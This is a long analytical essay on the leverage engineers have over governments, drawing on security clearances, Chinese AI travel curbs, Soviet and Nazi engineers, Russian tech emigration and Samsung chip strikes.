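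A clearance is official permission to see secret information. An American applicant for a high-level clearance answers questions about foreign contacts, debts, drug use and past associations, and investigators check the answers. Usually only citizens qualify, which excludes many of the foreign researchers at American AI companies. People who object to military work are also unlikely to apply. The government therefore gets a more willing workforce than the industry as a whole, even though it doesn't ask applicants whether they would refuse an order.

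A government can also threaten workers' jobs without formally dismissing anyone, because a person who loses a security clearance usually loses the job that requires it. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the reasons for denying one. In April 2025 President Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had contradicted his claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump also suspended the clearances of people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked, and Krebs resigned within days. A government could put the same pressure on an AI company that kept an outspoken engineer.

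Cleared staff also face prison if they disclose secrets, while employees who break non-disparagement terms risk only money. Each count under the Espionage Act can bring up to ten years, and a defendant generally cannot argue that the disclosure served the public. In 2018 a judge sentenced Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), to more than five years for giving journalists one report on Russian interference in American elections.

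### A single government project

Some people want the US government to bring advanced AI development into one programme, which could extend security clearances to all its core workers. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted the same year that the leading researchers would end up in a secure government facility. In November 2025 Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which connects national laboratories' computers and data with companies' AI. His order compared the mission's ambition to the Manhattan Project's but did not merge the companies.

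A single project would also leave engineers with only one employer, so those who objected could no longer take their scarce skills to a rival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to build superintelligence would have to be quick and secret, which would shut the public out while giving whoever controlled the system extreme power at home. They also doubt that a project on that scale could stay secret. Davidson and colleagues worry that executives or officials could cite security to keep the strongest systems for themselves. They advise governments to avoid centralising AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

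### China's limits on travel

China has restricted its AI researchers' travel in stages. In March 2025 officials reportedly advised AI executives not to visit the United States, according to The Decoder's *China reportedly now requires top AI researchers to get permission before leaving*. Under an earlier rule, some engineers only had to report their travel plans. By May 2026 leading staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek needed official approval to travel abroad, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg (Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms*, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI experts in private firms now required to secure approval* adds that officials chose people for their importance to China's AI plans, regardless of rank or employer. Companies were also asking top researchers to surrender their passports, according to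 The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*.

In September the approval rule spread to the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives, even for short trips. According to the Bloomberg report summarised by 黃 (2026) in *怕都跑去美國？*, this was not a blanket ban, and it was unclear how many families it affected.

China has also changed its published law, and regulations in force since 15 September let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken technology export rules in a way that endangers industrial or technological security. ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security or tech export* (2026) reports that those who endanger national security while abroad can be banned from leaving for six months to three years after they return. According to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC, 2026), central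 government departments decide such cases, or a provincial government does after an embassy has verified the conduct. China's internet regulator said the rules would not affect ordinary travellers.

The stated purpose of the travel limits is to keep technology in China, and there are no reports of officials using them against AI staff who refused work. But the limits weaken researchers' bargaining position. Foreign employers can no longer easily hire them away, and those whose families need permission to travel have another reason to stay on good terms with officials. Researchers can still move between Chinese companies. InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026) recounts Bloomberg's view that the policy might push ambitious people to leave early in their careers. If so, those who stayed would be the ones who minded the limits least.

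### Can a government force engineers to work?

American law gives the government more power over companies than over their staff. Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the president can require a company to accept government orders and fill them before others. Amodei said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on Claude. Lawyers disagreed about whether the Act could force a company to change its product, and the Pentagon used the supply-chain label instead. The Act expressly excludes employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labour except as a punishment for crime. The government could therefore order Anthropic to supply a model, but the engineers could still resign.

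In February 2016 a federal court ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and some of its engineers told the New York Times that they might refuse the work or quit if the company lost. The FBI withdrew in March after an outside party found another way into the phone, so the engineers' threat, which may have been credible, was never tested.

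Some countries also compel help by law. In Australia, a 2018 law lets agencies order technology providers to build capabilities to help investigators, and people who reveal an order can be imprisoned for up to five years. The definition of a provider is broad enough to cover some individual developers, though the government denies that the law could force employees to act without their employer's knowledge. China's 2017 intelligence law requires organisations and citizens to support the state's intelligence work.

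Conscription would give a government the most direct control. In 1946 Truman asked Congress for power to draft railway strikers into the army. The strike ended as he spoke, and the House approved the idea but the Senate rejected it. Congress would have to pass a new law to draft engineers today. The Manhattan Project used drafted technicians in its Special Engineer Detachment, and two of them were among the 69 people who co-signed Szilard's petition despite being under military discipline. A government would also struggle to tell whether a conscripted researcher was working slowly on purpose, since good researchers often spend months on ideas that fail.

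### Spies, whistleblowers and small teams

AI companies have good reasons for security that are unrelated to dissent. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage for China's benefit and of stealing trade secrets about Google's AI chips and supercomputers. A thief who copied a finished model's weights could run the model without any of the people who built it, so protecting the weights also protects whatever influence those people have.

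Screening does not catch everyone. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed the atomic bomb's design from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, and officials did not identify him until 1950. Screening also misses people who go on to disclose wrongdoing. Daniel Ellsberg had a clearance when he copied the Pentagon Papers, the secret history of the Vietnam War that newspapers published in 1971. Edward Snowden, who revealed the NSA's mass surveillance in 2013, had worked as a systems administrator and could see far more than most analysts. Such leaks do not stop the work directly, but they inform people who can. Two years after Snowden's disclosures, Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' phone records.

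The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, responded to Snowden's leaks by announcing that the agency would cut about 90% of its systems administrators and automate their work. This suggests that he saw technical staff with wide access as a risk that screening could not remove.

Clearances can also make the remaining staff harder to replace. Suppose 40 cleared engineers maintain an AI system on a classified network, and it can run for two months without them. If new staff need six months to get a clearance, a complete walkout would leave the agency with four months of failures or poor service. Top-secret clearances have often taken longer than six months. Uncleared colleagues might know the software just as well but would not be allowed access to the system. An agency could shorten the gap with temporary clearances or another contractor's cleared staff. The government's screening would also make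 the 40 less likely than their colleagues to walk out.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a way to keep AI projects secure without leaving their leaders unchecked. They want security that even senior executives cannot get around, for instance to use a model without its safeguards. They also want each company to tell outsiders what its models can do, what rules the models follow and how the company uses its computing power. Someone outside the project could then notice a misuse that compartmentalized staff had missed. The 2024 open letter on the right to warn offered a similar compromise, since its signers accepted that companies could protect trade secrets.

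Cleared staff at American intelligence agencies can take a complaint to an inspector general, an official watchdog, and through that office to Congress. In 2019 a CIA officer used this channel to report that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate a political rival. The inspector general judged the complaint credible and urgent. The administration at first withheld it from Congress, but the House impeached Trump that December. The Senate acquitted him, and two months later he dismissed the inspector general. A similar channel would give cleared AI staff little protection if the person they were complaining about could dismiss the official who received the complaint.

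## Why have engineers so often worked for authoritarian governments?

Most engineers who worked for authoritarian governments did so because the state offered them good careers, because refusing was dangerous, or both. Very few used the leverage their jobs gave them against a ruler, even when replacing them would have taken years. Those who objected usually kept quiet or left the country.

### Threat: Stalin's engineers

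In 1919, Veblen imagined a strike by engineers. Russia had recently had something like one, when technical specialists and other civil servants went on strike against the Bolsheviks after they seized power in 1917. Most of these strikes ended during 1918, according to the historian Kendall Bailes, quoted in *Revolt of the Engineers, Part IV* (Saint-Andre, 2004).

The new government then paid for the specialists' cooperation. Lenin said that most of them disliked the Soviet regime but that "without them we cannot build communism". By the mid-1920s they had good salaries and privileges, according to a 2016 book review in the New Statesman. They also ran much of the economy. Stalin's ally Vyacheslav Molotov counted only 138 Communist engineers in Soviet industrial enterprises in 1928, according to Fitzpatrick's *Stalin and the Making of a New Elite, 1928-1939*. In some plants the non-Communist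 experts made the decisions while Communist directors signed the papers and went to the meetings.

In March 1928 the state prosecutor accused a large group of mining engineers from the Shakhty region of sabotage and conspiring with foreign powers. Two senior coal officials read the news during a business trip in Europe, decided they were safe and went home, where the police arrested them too. Fifty-three people stood trial in Moscow. According to the encyclopedia article *Shakhty Trial*, 23 of them insisted they were innocent and a few others withdrew their confessions in court. The judges convicted all but four, and the state executed five.

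Alexei Rykov, the head of government, warned the party that it could not replace the experts and that its industrialisation drive would fail without them. Stalin thought their importance was the reason to attack them. He argued that they had been able to commit sabotage because they were in charge, not the Communists above them, and that the party therefore had to train its own engineers. Fitzpatrick adds that the issue helped Stalin politically by making opponents such as Rykov look soft on the bourgeoisie.

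Another show trial followed in November 1930. Prosecutors accused prominent engineers and economists of forming a secret "Industrial Party" and plotting a coup with French help, and the defendants confessed. The court sentenced five of them to death, but the government commuted the sentences to long prison terms.

*From Inzhener to ITR* (Vidumsky 2011) gives estimates of 2,000 to 7,000 Soviet engineers arrested from 1928 to 1932. That would be 13% to 47% of the roughly 15,000 engineers in the country before the arrests began, but the profession was growing fast, so the real share was probably lower. According to the Russian site bibliotekar.ru, a Russian émigré newspaper in Berlin reported in 1931 that 7,000 of 35,000 engineers (20%) were in prison, but the emigrants had no access to police records.

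Meanwhile about 60,000 new engineers graduated, many of them former factory workers, and the number employed in industry rose from 18,000 to 74,000. Replacing the old profession therefore took about five years, far longer than Soviet industry could have run without engineers. If all 15,000 of the old engineers had stopped work in 1928, they would probably have wrecked Stalin's plan. But he never had to replace them all at once, because he arrested only some and the rest kept working. Many of those he arrested also worked for him in prison.

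### What fear did to output

The terror made individual engineers less useful, even though Soviet industry grew quickly during these years. Police and prosecutors could treat almost any failure as "wrecking", the crime of sabotaging the economy, and factory engineers needed permission from high officials to change how they made things. Zara Witkin, an American engineer working in the Soviet Union, spent three days in 1932 looking for someone willing to approve his plans for a lumber depot. According to a 1931 report from the Donbas coal region, even specialists with valuable suggestions waited for someone else to act on them.

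Vidumsky also describes how badly the state trained the replacements. By 1936 Soviet engineering had about 900 specialities, with one degree for designing locomotives and another for railcars. At a technical council in 1932 Witkin found that none of the engineers present could analyse the cost of a structure or calculate how much material it needed. The effect of fear is hard to separate from the effects of hurried training and of central planning, which also took decisions away from engineers.

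Stalin ended the campaign in 1931 and offered engineers better pay, status and living standards, which suggests that fear alone was not getting him the work he wanted. Economists disagree about what coercion achieved among Soviet workers as a whole. *In the shadow of the Gulag* (Miller and Smith, 2015) argues that the threat of imprisonment let the state pay lower wages to people outside the camps and so invest more. *Accumulation and Labor Coercion Under Late Stalinism* (Gregory and Harrison, 2004) suggests that coercion may not have increased investment, and that the economy did better after Stalin's successors reduced coercion. *Trading Effort for Freedom* (Ertz) shows that even inside the camps, administrators shortened the sentences of prisoners who met or beat their targets.

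### Prison design bureaus

In May 1930 the Soviet secret police and the main economic council ordered engineers convicted of wrecking to work on police premises, with the books and equipment they needed. Prisoners called these laboratories *sharashkas*. According to Lateral's *Science in the Sharashki*, the government did not trust specialists trained before the revolution, but these specialists knew more than the new graduates, and imprisoning them let the government use their knowledge while watching them.

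Leonid Ramzin, a leading defendant in the Industrial Party trial, kept designing boilers in custody. The government pardoned him in 1932 and gave him a Stalin Prize in 1943. Later prisoners did some of the country's most important military work. Andrei Tupolev's team designed the Tu-2 bomber, and Vladimir Petlyakov's team designed the Pe-2, of which Soviet factories built more than 11,000. Sergei Korolev worked on aircraft and rocket engines as a prisoner, and in 1957 his R-7 rocket launched the first satellite. Léon Theremin, known in the West for his electronic musical instrument, built a listening device that Soviet agents hid in the American ambassador's Moscow residence.

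These results show that a state can get inventive work from people it has imprisoned. The prisoners had a strong reason to cooperate, since the alternative was usually a labour camp. Korolev had already barely survived a gold-mining camp in Siberia. It was also fairly easy to tell whether the prisoners were trying by how well their aircraft flew.

But the bureaus do not show that imprisonment made engineers more productive, because the police had arrested designers who were already successful, and nobody can know what they would have built in freedom. In January 1938 the police shot Ivan Kleimyonov and Georgy Langemak, who had run the rocket institute where Korolev worked, so the terror deprived the Soviet Union of some of the expertise it was trying to exploit.

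### Reward: engineers in Nazi Germany

The Nazis persecuted Jewish and left-wing engineers but got the others to work for them mostly by offering jobs. Many German engineers had been unemployed during the Depression. *The Perils of Professionalism* (Jarausch 2012, first published in 1986) compares engineers with lawyers and teachers. Rearmament put engineers in demand everywhere, and of the three groups, only engineers rose in social standing. Their professional bodies expelled about 1,500 Jewish colleagues, which also reduced competition for work.

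By 1937 about 81,000 of Germany's 222,000 engineers belonged to organisations under Nazi leadership. That figure probably overstates their enthusiasm, because Fritz Todt, who built the motorways, had absorbed existing professional associations and their members. Jarausch concludes that getting jobs back affected engineers' working lives more than ideology did, and that many "did not bother to reflect on what they were building for".

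Other scholars give belief more weight. Rohkramer (2003) objects in *Die Vision einer deutschen Technik* that discontent with the previous government cannot by itself explain the Nazis' success, because the party appealed to many social groups and ideologies. *The Nazi Engineers*, an essay by a teacher of engineering students, argues that engineers embraced an evil ideology that underlay their technology. *Serving a Criminal Regime* (T-invariant, 2025) describes German universities as already strongly nationalist and antisemitic in the 1920s, so many engineers had encountered parts of this ideology before 1933. But Todt sent engineers on courses in Nazi racial doctrine, which suggests that not all of them were convinced.

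It is impossible to tell from the evidence how much these engineers were driven by ambition and how much by belief. Those who wanted promotion after 1933 had reason to sound like committed Nazis, and after 1945 they had reason to say they had only cared about machines.

Ambition is easy to see in the case of Kurt Prüfer, who worked for Topf and Sons, a firm in Erfurt that built the crematorium ovens at Auschwitz. In 1941 he threatened to resign over his salary, and his skills were scarce enough that the firm raised it. He later told Soviet interrogators that he had known about the gas chambers.

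Between 1932 and 1938, German engineers' bargaining position improved. The number of students at the country's technical universities fell from 20,834 to 9,524 while the arms industry was expanding. There is little sign that engineers used their growing scarcity to influence what the government did.

### Reward: China's surveillance industry

Chinese companies that sell face recognition to the police also benefit commercially from doing so. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that local governments in China bought more face-recognition AI after political unrest, and that these purchases reduced later unrest. The companies that won the contracts went on to develop more software for both the government and private customers. Police contracts can therefore help the careers even of engineers who never work on police systems.

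Engineers also find it harder to see the purpose of their work when their company serves a mixture of customers. SenseTime, one of China's best-known face-recognition companies, earned nearly half of its 2021 revenue from "smart city" systems, but it also sold software for phones and cars. An engineer who joined to improve phone cameras might contribute to the city systems too.

Researchers know much less about the engineers than about the contracts. If surveillance companies have to pay more than other technology companies for the same skills, that would suggest many engineers dislike the work. Procurement records, the most detailed source on the industry, cannot show whether companies pay such a premium.

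Surveys of other educated Chinese people offer some clues. In a 2018 survey of internet users by the political scientist Genia Kostka, about 80% approved of social credit systems, which score or blacklist people and companies for their conduct. Approval was highest among wealthier and better-educated people. But in a later experiment by Xu Xu, Kostka and Xun Cao, Chinese college students became less supportive after reading that the government could use the systems for repression, so some of the approval may rest on not knowing about this use. Respondents may also hide criticism from researchers, and neither study was about AI engineers.

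Chinese programmers have protested publicly about their own working conditions. In 2019 they used GitHub to campaign against "996" schedules (9 a.m. to 9 p.m., six days a week), and the page collected more than 200,000 endorsements. Objections to censorship are harder to find. In 2021 the news site Protocol published an anonymous account by a former ByteDance employee who had worked on the company's censorship tools. Officials had wanted software that would detect when a livestreamer was speaking Uyghur, the language of a persecuted minority in western China. The team decided not to build it, partly because they had too little Uyghur data. Engineers can refuse safely by citing technical problems, so outsiders cannot tell how many such decisions are really objections.

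### Leaving: Russia after February 2022

The Russian government estimated that more than 100,000 technology workers, about 10% of the industry's workforce, left the country in 2022 and did not return. The Bell's *Russia’s IT exodus and the Kremlin’s futile efforts to reverse it* cites a source close to the digital ministry who said that about 35,000 left in the spring, after the invasion of Ukraine, and another 70,000 to 80,000 after the government began calling up reservists in September. The draft thus seems to have driven out at least twice as many people as the invasion did, so many of them may have left more to avoid the army than to protest against the war.

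GitHub profiles suggest a similar number. Of the active developers who gave a Russian location in February 2021, 11.1% listed another country by November 2022, compared with 2.8% in nearby countries outside the war. Another 13.2% had hidden their location and 3.5% had deleted their accounts. Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Code running out* (2023) therefore reported that one in four might have gone, although some who hid their location were probably still in Russia. The 11.1% who had clearly left had made 14% of the group's code contributions and had 20% of its links with developers abroad.

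Russia kept much of the labor of the people who left. The digital minister, Maxut Shadayev, said 80% of them still worked for the Russian market from abroad. If he was right, about 20,000 people, or 2% of the workforce, stopped working for it. He had a reason to play down the loss, but remote work was certainly common.

No good measurement exists of how much the exodus harmed the Russian state. The government offered technology workers tax breaks, cheap mortgages and exemption from the call-up to keep them in the country. It also kept building tools of control, slowing down YouTube in 2024 and launching a state-backed messaging service, Max, in 2025. It might have done more if the workers who left had stayed, but their departure clearly did not stop it.

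The damage from losing experts can appear slowly. German universities that lost scholars under the Nazis produced less research for decades, while those that lost buildings to bombing recovered sooner. Such damage can be severe but come too late to limit the ruler who caused it. Emigration from Russia and from Belarus, where many developers left after the crackdown of 2020, also removed people who might have protested. China's travel limits make it harder for leading researchers to leave.

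### Did Soviet physicists win concessions?

Soviet physicists are the usual example of specialists who won concessions from a dictator because he needed them. For decades party philosophers had attacked relativity and quantum mechanics as "idealist" (at odds with Marxist materialism). In August 1948 Stalin let the agronomist Trofim Lysenko suppress genetics, and officials then planned a 1949 conference to do something similar to physics. They invited 600 physicists, according to Osservatorio Balcani e Caucaso's *Stalin, the big bang and quantum physics*, but the conference never took place.

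In the usual account, Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic bomb project, told its overseer, the police chief Lavrenty Beria, that the bomb depended on both theories. Beria told Stalin, who cancelled the conference. *The nuclear shield in the 'thirty-year war' of physicists against ignorant criticism* (Vizgin, 1999) argues that physicists used the project to protect physics through the 1940s and 1950s, and so saved it from the fate of biology.

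The cancellation is well documented, but the reason for it is not. Planning records show that the organisers repeatedly postponed the conference, but not why they finally dropped it. The conversation between Kurchatov and Beria comes from a story that Kurchatov's deputy told later. Kojevnikov (1996) interprets such disputes, including the one in physics, as rituals of Stalinist political culture, so both the bomb and moves within the ritual may have affected the outcome. The bomb is still the most likely reason, since the first Soviet test was only months away.

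Being useful protected Soviet scientists only if Stalin recognised that they were useful. The Soviet Union needed food at least as much as it needed a bomb, but Stalin believed that Lysenko would raise harvests and that the geneticists would not.

Soviet physicists kept the right to use their own theories, which Stalin needed them to use to build the bomb. They gained no say over the bomb or over the prisoners who built the project's secret sites. Kojevnikov (1999) finds that Soviet scientists and politicians influenced each other, though not as equals, and that scientists had some real access to political decisions.

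Individuals sometimes won favours. The physicist Pyotr Kapitsa got his colleague Lev Landau out of prison in 1939 by vouching for him to the authorities. Late in 1945 he complained to Stalin about Beria and asked to leave the bomb project. Stalin let him leave, but Kapitsa lost his institute the next year.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, had less choice at first. Beria personally offered him a post at the secret weapons laboratory in Sarov, and he could not refuse it, according to the site sakharov.space. He moved there in 1950. In 1961, when he was one of the country's most valuable weapons designers, he asked Nikita Khrushchev not to resume nuclear tests. Khrushchev told him to leave politics to the politicians, and the tests went ahead. The authorities barred Sakharov from secret work after one of his essays appeared abroad in 1968, and they sent him into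 internal exile in 1980.

Leading German engineers had no more success while the regime was strong. Todt, by then armaments minister, told Hitler in November 1941 that Germany could no longer win the war by military means, and Hitler ignored him. In March 1945 Hitler ordered the destruction of German industry and transport. Factory managers, officers and Todt's successor, Albert Speer, obstructed much of it, though Speer later exaggerated his part. By then Germany was weeks from defeat, and the managers wanted their factories intact after the war.

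### Which explanation fits best?

Engineers may be no more obedient than other professionals. Lawyers and teachers also worked for the Nazis, who controlled engineers' organisations less tightly than they controlled those two professions. In Iran, oil workers, including technicians, helped to bring down the shah. An explanation that applies only to engineers therefore needs evidence that they behave differently from other professionals, and that evidence is thin.

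Engineering courses may teach people to treat the purpose of their work as somebody else's responsibility. The sociologist Erin Cech followed students in four American engineering programmes and reported in 2014 that their concern for public welfare declined as they studied. But she did not test whether they would later obey a dictator. Technical training also does not always make people politically passive. In *Engineers of Jihad* (2016), Diego Gambetta and Steffen Hertog found far more engineers among violent Islamists than you would expect from their share of graduates. Saudi Arabia, where engineers could find good jobs, was an exception.

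**Dependence on state money.** The state is often the only possible customer for a big technical project. The article *Techniker an der Macht* compares engineers who became politicians in Germany and the United States between 1930 and 1970, and attributes their rise more to lavish state spending on infrastructure than to any professional ideology. This explanation fits democracies as well as dictatorships. It accounts for Germany in the 1930s and the Chinese contracts, but not for why people with good offers abroad stay.

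Nationalism is one reason engineers have worked for authoritarian governments. Sakharov later wrote that he had thought Soviet weapons were necessary to balance America's. Many scientists on the Manhattan Project similarly wanted to build a bomb before Germany did. Patriotism can lead people to do the same work for very different governments.

**Belief in the project.** Holloway (2017) describes science and technology as central to the Bolsheviks' promise of a modern society that would surpass capitalism. That promise appealed to engineers, especially to the factory workers whom Stalin had sent to engineering schools, because they owed their careers to the Bolshevik project.

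The best way to judge how much fear mattered is to look at what people did when it eased. After Stalin died in 1953, the Soviet physicist Lev Landau, who had done calculations for the hydrogen bomb, stopped working on weapons and told a colleague that he was no longer afraid. Most of the other weapons scientists stayed in their jobs, which were interesting and well paid.

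## How much can strikes at chipmakers and data centers achieve?

Chip workers can win large payouts by threatening to strike. In May 2026, staff in Samsung's memory-chip business secured bonuses of up to 600 million won (about $400,000) each by threatening an 18-day strike. The South Korean government threatened to ban the strike even though the dispute was about sharing profits, not about who would use the chips. Data-center technicians are in a weaker position, because many of them work for contractors and because operators can often move computing to another site.

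### Samsung's first strike, 2024

Samsung Electronics, the largest maker of memory chips, kept unions out for more than 50 years. By 2024 the National Samsung Electronics Union had about 30,000 members, almost a quarter of the company's South Korean staff. That May it called the first strike in Samsung's history, which began with a one-day walkout on 7 June. DRAMeXchange, a site that tracks memory prices, predicted no effect on supply. The strikers were mainly office staff in Seoul, many people had already booked leave because the day before was a public holiday, and chip plants need few people to run them.

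A longer strike began on 8 July. The union had said 6,540 members would join, according to ABC News' *Samsung Electronics workers announce 'indefinite' strike*. About 5,000 did, or 15% of the membership, according to Asia Business Daily's *'Real Strike' Looms as Samsung Union Grows More Hardline*. Samsung reported no disruption, but the union said the strike had caused some. The union wanted a 5.6% pay rise and management offered 5.1%, according to Daum's *Samsung Electronics employees to resume work after 25-day walkout*. Members were losing wages and went back after 25 days without a deal. Their agreement the following March gave them an average rise of 5.1%, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Union Approves Tentative Wage and Collective Agreement*.

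In 2024 the chip industry was only just recovering from a slump, so lost output would have cost Samsung little. By 2026 AI companies were buying memory faster than manufacturers could make it.

### SK Hynix's bonuses and the 2026 dispute

In September 2025 Samsung's rival SK Hynix agreed to pay staff 10% of its annual operating profit for ten years, with no cap on individual bonuses. Its unions won this without a strike. Samsung's union later said SK Hynix's bonuses for the year had been more than three times Samsung's.

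Samsung employees then rushed to join a newer union, usually called the Super-Enterprise Union. Its membership rose from about 6,300 in September 2025 to more than 76,000 in April 2026, according to JURIST's *Samsung Electronics reaches last-minute wage deal with labor union* (2026). The union demanded 15% of operating profit and an end to the rule that limited bonuses to half a year's salary. Samsung had just reported a record quarterly operating profit of 57.2 trillion won ($38 billion), eight times the figure a year earlier.

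| | 2024 strike | 2026 strike threat |
|---|---|---|
| Union members | About 30,000 | More than 70,000 |
| Taking part | About 5,000 | About 45,000 expected |
| Length | 25 days | 18 days planned, called off |
| Chip market | Recovering from a slump | Severe shortage |
| Main demand | 5.6% pay rise | 15% of operating profit as bonuses |
| Result | No deal, then 5.1% the next year | 10.5% of chip results as bonuses, 6.2% pay rise |

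The two sides settled on 20 May, about 90 minutes before the strike was due to start, after the labour minister stepped in to mediate (Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung strike averted as labor, management reach tentative deal*). For ten years, the chip division will set aside 10.5% of an agreed measure of its results for bonuses, without a cap, provided it earns at least 200 trillion won a year until 2028 and 100 trillion a year after that. Samsung pays these bonuses in shares. Staff can sell a third at once and the rest over the next two years.

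Members approved the deal with 73.7% in favor, but support was 80.6% in the larger union, which consists mostly of chip staff, and only 21.1% in the National Samsung Electronics Union, according to Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Electronics Performance Bonus Agreement Passed with 73.7% Approval*. Employees who make phones and appliances got shares worth 6 million won, a hundredth of the largest memory bonuses. *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks* (Fan, 2026) reports that the larger union lost its majority status within weeks. The union restricted membership to chip workers in September, and by December it was down to 53,595 members, according to *삼성전자 양대 노조, 0시 나란히 교섭 요구…2027년 임단협 시동* (박, 2026).

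So the union's organisational power shrank soon after its greatest success. Much of its membership had joined for the bonus, which went mainly to one part of the company. The Straits Times' *Samsung’s $516,400 bonus fuels labour disputes across South Korea* (2026) reports that unions in other industries were making similar demands by July, and that some also wanted protection against AI.

### Why a short strike does little damage

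When workers at a chip plant strike, most of the machines keep running until something needs attention. Chips are made on silicon discs called wafers, which go through hundreds of steps over roughly three months. The plants run day and night, and overhead vehicles carry the wafers from machine to machine. Staff repair the machines, switch them to new products and investigate faults. During a strike, supervisors and engineers who are not taking part can deal with the most urgent problems and put off the rest.

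The Samsung union held a rally at the Pyeongtaek plant on 23 April 2026, and many members skipped the night shift that followed. Output of memory chips fell by 18.4%. Output in the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs, fell by 58.1%, and the worst-hit foundry line lost 74.3%. Asia Business Daily's *Memory Line Production Output Drops by 18%* explains that a memory line makes a few standard products in huge numbers and runs almost automatically once it is stable, while a foundry handles dozens or hundreds of designs at once and needs skilled people at many steps.

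Reuters' *Samsung's chip output drops 18% overnight as workers protest over pay* (2026) attributes the two overall figures to the union, which had reason to make the effect look large. Some of the lost work may also have been made up the next day.

Even at that rate, Samsung would have lost only about three days' output of memory chips in an 18-day strike. Customers and manufacturers held enough DRAM, the main type of computer memory, to last four to six weeks, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Begins Preemptive Strike Measures on May 14* (2026). If Samsung's Korean plants had instead stopped completely for 18 days and then run at half speed for three weeks, they would have lost about 28 days' production. Those plants made 46.8% of the world's DRAM in 2024, according to DRAMeXchange, so the world would have lost about 13 days' supply, still less than the stocks.

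Prices would have risen long before the stocks ran out. Some analysts argued that slower production might even help Samsung, because it would earn more on each chip it sold. A strike during a shortage can therefore hurt the employer's customers more than the employer. This fits Fox-Hodess's argument that when dockworkers stop work at a choke point, they give the state a reason to step in.

### Why a long one could be costly

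A sudden stop badly disrupts a chip plant. Its machines have to stay within narrow limits of temperature and pressure, and a wafer can spoil if it sits too long between steps. When a winter storm cut the power to Samsung's factory in Austin, Texas, in February 2021, the company lost about 71,000 wafers and took around six weeks to return to nearly normal production.

Samsung prepared for the 2026 strike by gradually slowing production. It took about 15,000 pods, holding some 360,000 wafers, out of the automated transport system so that they would not be trapped inside (Asia Business Daily's *We Can't Just Let Them Be Damaged Inside*). According to Financial News (2026), it also cut the number of new wafers entering some lines by about 30% and gave priority to the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) used beside AI processors. The threat of a strike had therefore reduced Samsung's output somewhat a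 week before the strike date.

TrendForce (2026) cites industry sources who thought substitutes could not have covered for 30,000 to 40,000 strikers. South Korean law also forbids employers from bringing in outside replacements during a lawful strike, though they can reassign staff who keep working. Estimates of the time needed to restore production afterwards ranged from two weeks to more than a month.

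Estimates of what the strike would cost varied widely. The union said about 1 trillion won ($660 million) a day. The prime minister, Kim Min-seok, warned of up to 100 trillion won in economic damage if Samsung had to throw away half-made wafers. Some industry observers thought a 5% slowdown in memory production would cost less than 1 trillion won in revenue. They assumed quarterly sales of about 23 trillion won, which looks far too low for a company that had just made 57.2 trillion won in profit. The prime minister's figure was probably too high, because Samsung was already protecting its wafers and a court had ordered the unions to help.

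Customers would have had few alternatives. Samsung and SK Hynix together make about two-thirds of the world's memory chips, according to Newsday (2026), and SK Hynix was already selling all it could produce. A buyer also has to test a new supplier's high-bandwidth memory with its own processors, which takes months.

### TSMC and Arizona

TSMC makes most of the world's advanced processors, so a strike there could do more damage than one at Samsung. But TSMC has no union to call one, and its founder, Morris Chang, openly opposed unions. Taiwan allows 30 employees to form a union, so the law is not the main obstacle. TSMC pays far more than most Taiwanese employers and shares its profits without bargaining over them. For 2024 it set aside about NT$140 billion for bonuses and profit sharing, roughly $50,000 per employee. Samsung's staff organised when a rival began to pay much more, but no rival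 in Taiwan pays much more than TSMC.

TSMC's first dispute with strong unions was over the construction of its plant in Phoenix, Arizona. In 2023 the company delayed the start of production from 2024 to 2025, blamed a shortage of skilled installers, and sought visas for about 500 workers from Taiwan. The local pipefitters' union petitioned against the visas and accused the company of making excuses. That December TSMC and the state's building unions reached an agreement on training, safety and local hiring that allowed for some foreign specialists, and the plant was making chips by the end of 2024.

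The building unions had influence because the plant was unfinished. They do not represent the people who now operate it.

Construction workers in South Korea have had similar influence. *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply* (Chen, 2026) reports that a June 2026 strike by drivers of ready-mix concrete trucks stalled work on new Samsung and SK Hynix plants. These drivers need no knowledge of chips, but a plant can't be built without them. Existing plants kept running, so such a strike affects chip supply only a year or more later.

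### How governments limit chip strikes

South Korea has three ways to limit a strike at a chip plant, and it used or threatened two of them against the Samsung union in a single week.

On 18 May 2026 the Suwon District Court ordered Samsung's unions to maintain normal staffing for safety systems and wafer protection, with a fine of 100 million won a day for each union that broke the order. Samsung wanted about 7,000 of its 78,000 chip employees to stay at work. But the order allowed for weekend as well as weekday staffing levels, and the union concluded that fewer than 7,000 would be enough and that the strike could go ahead (Kim (2026), in *‘Maintain normal levels’ in court ruling*).

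The day before, the prime minister had threatened to use emergency arbitration. Under this power the labour minister can stop a strike that endangers the national economy or daily life. Strikers must return to work at once and may not strike again for 30 days, and those who continue can face criminal penalties. If mediation fails, a government commission imposes a settlement. The government has used the power only four times since 1963, most recently against airline pilots in 2005, according to Asia Business Daily's *Government Hints at Invoking 'Last Resort' Emergency Mediation Authority*. The International Labour Organization has repeatedly advised South Korea to abolish it.

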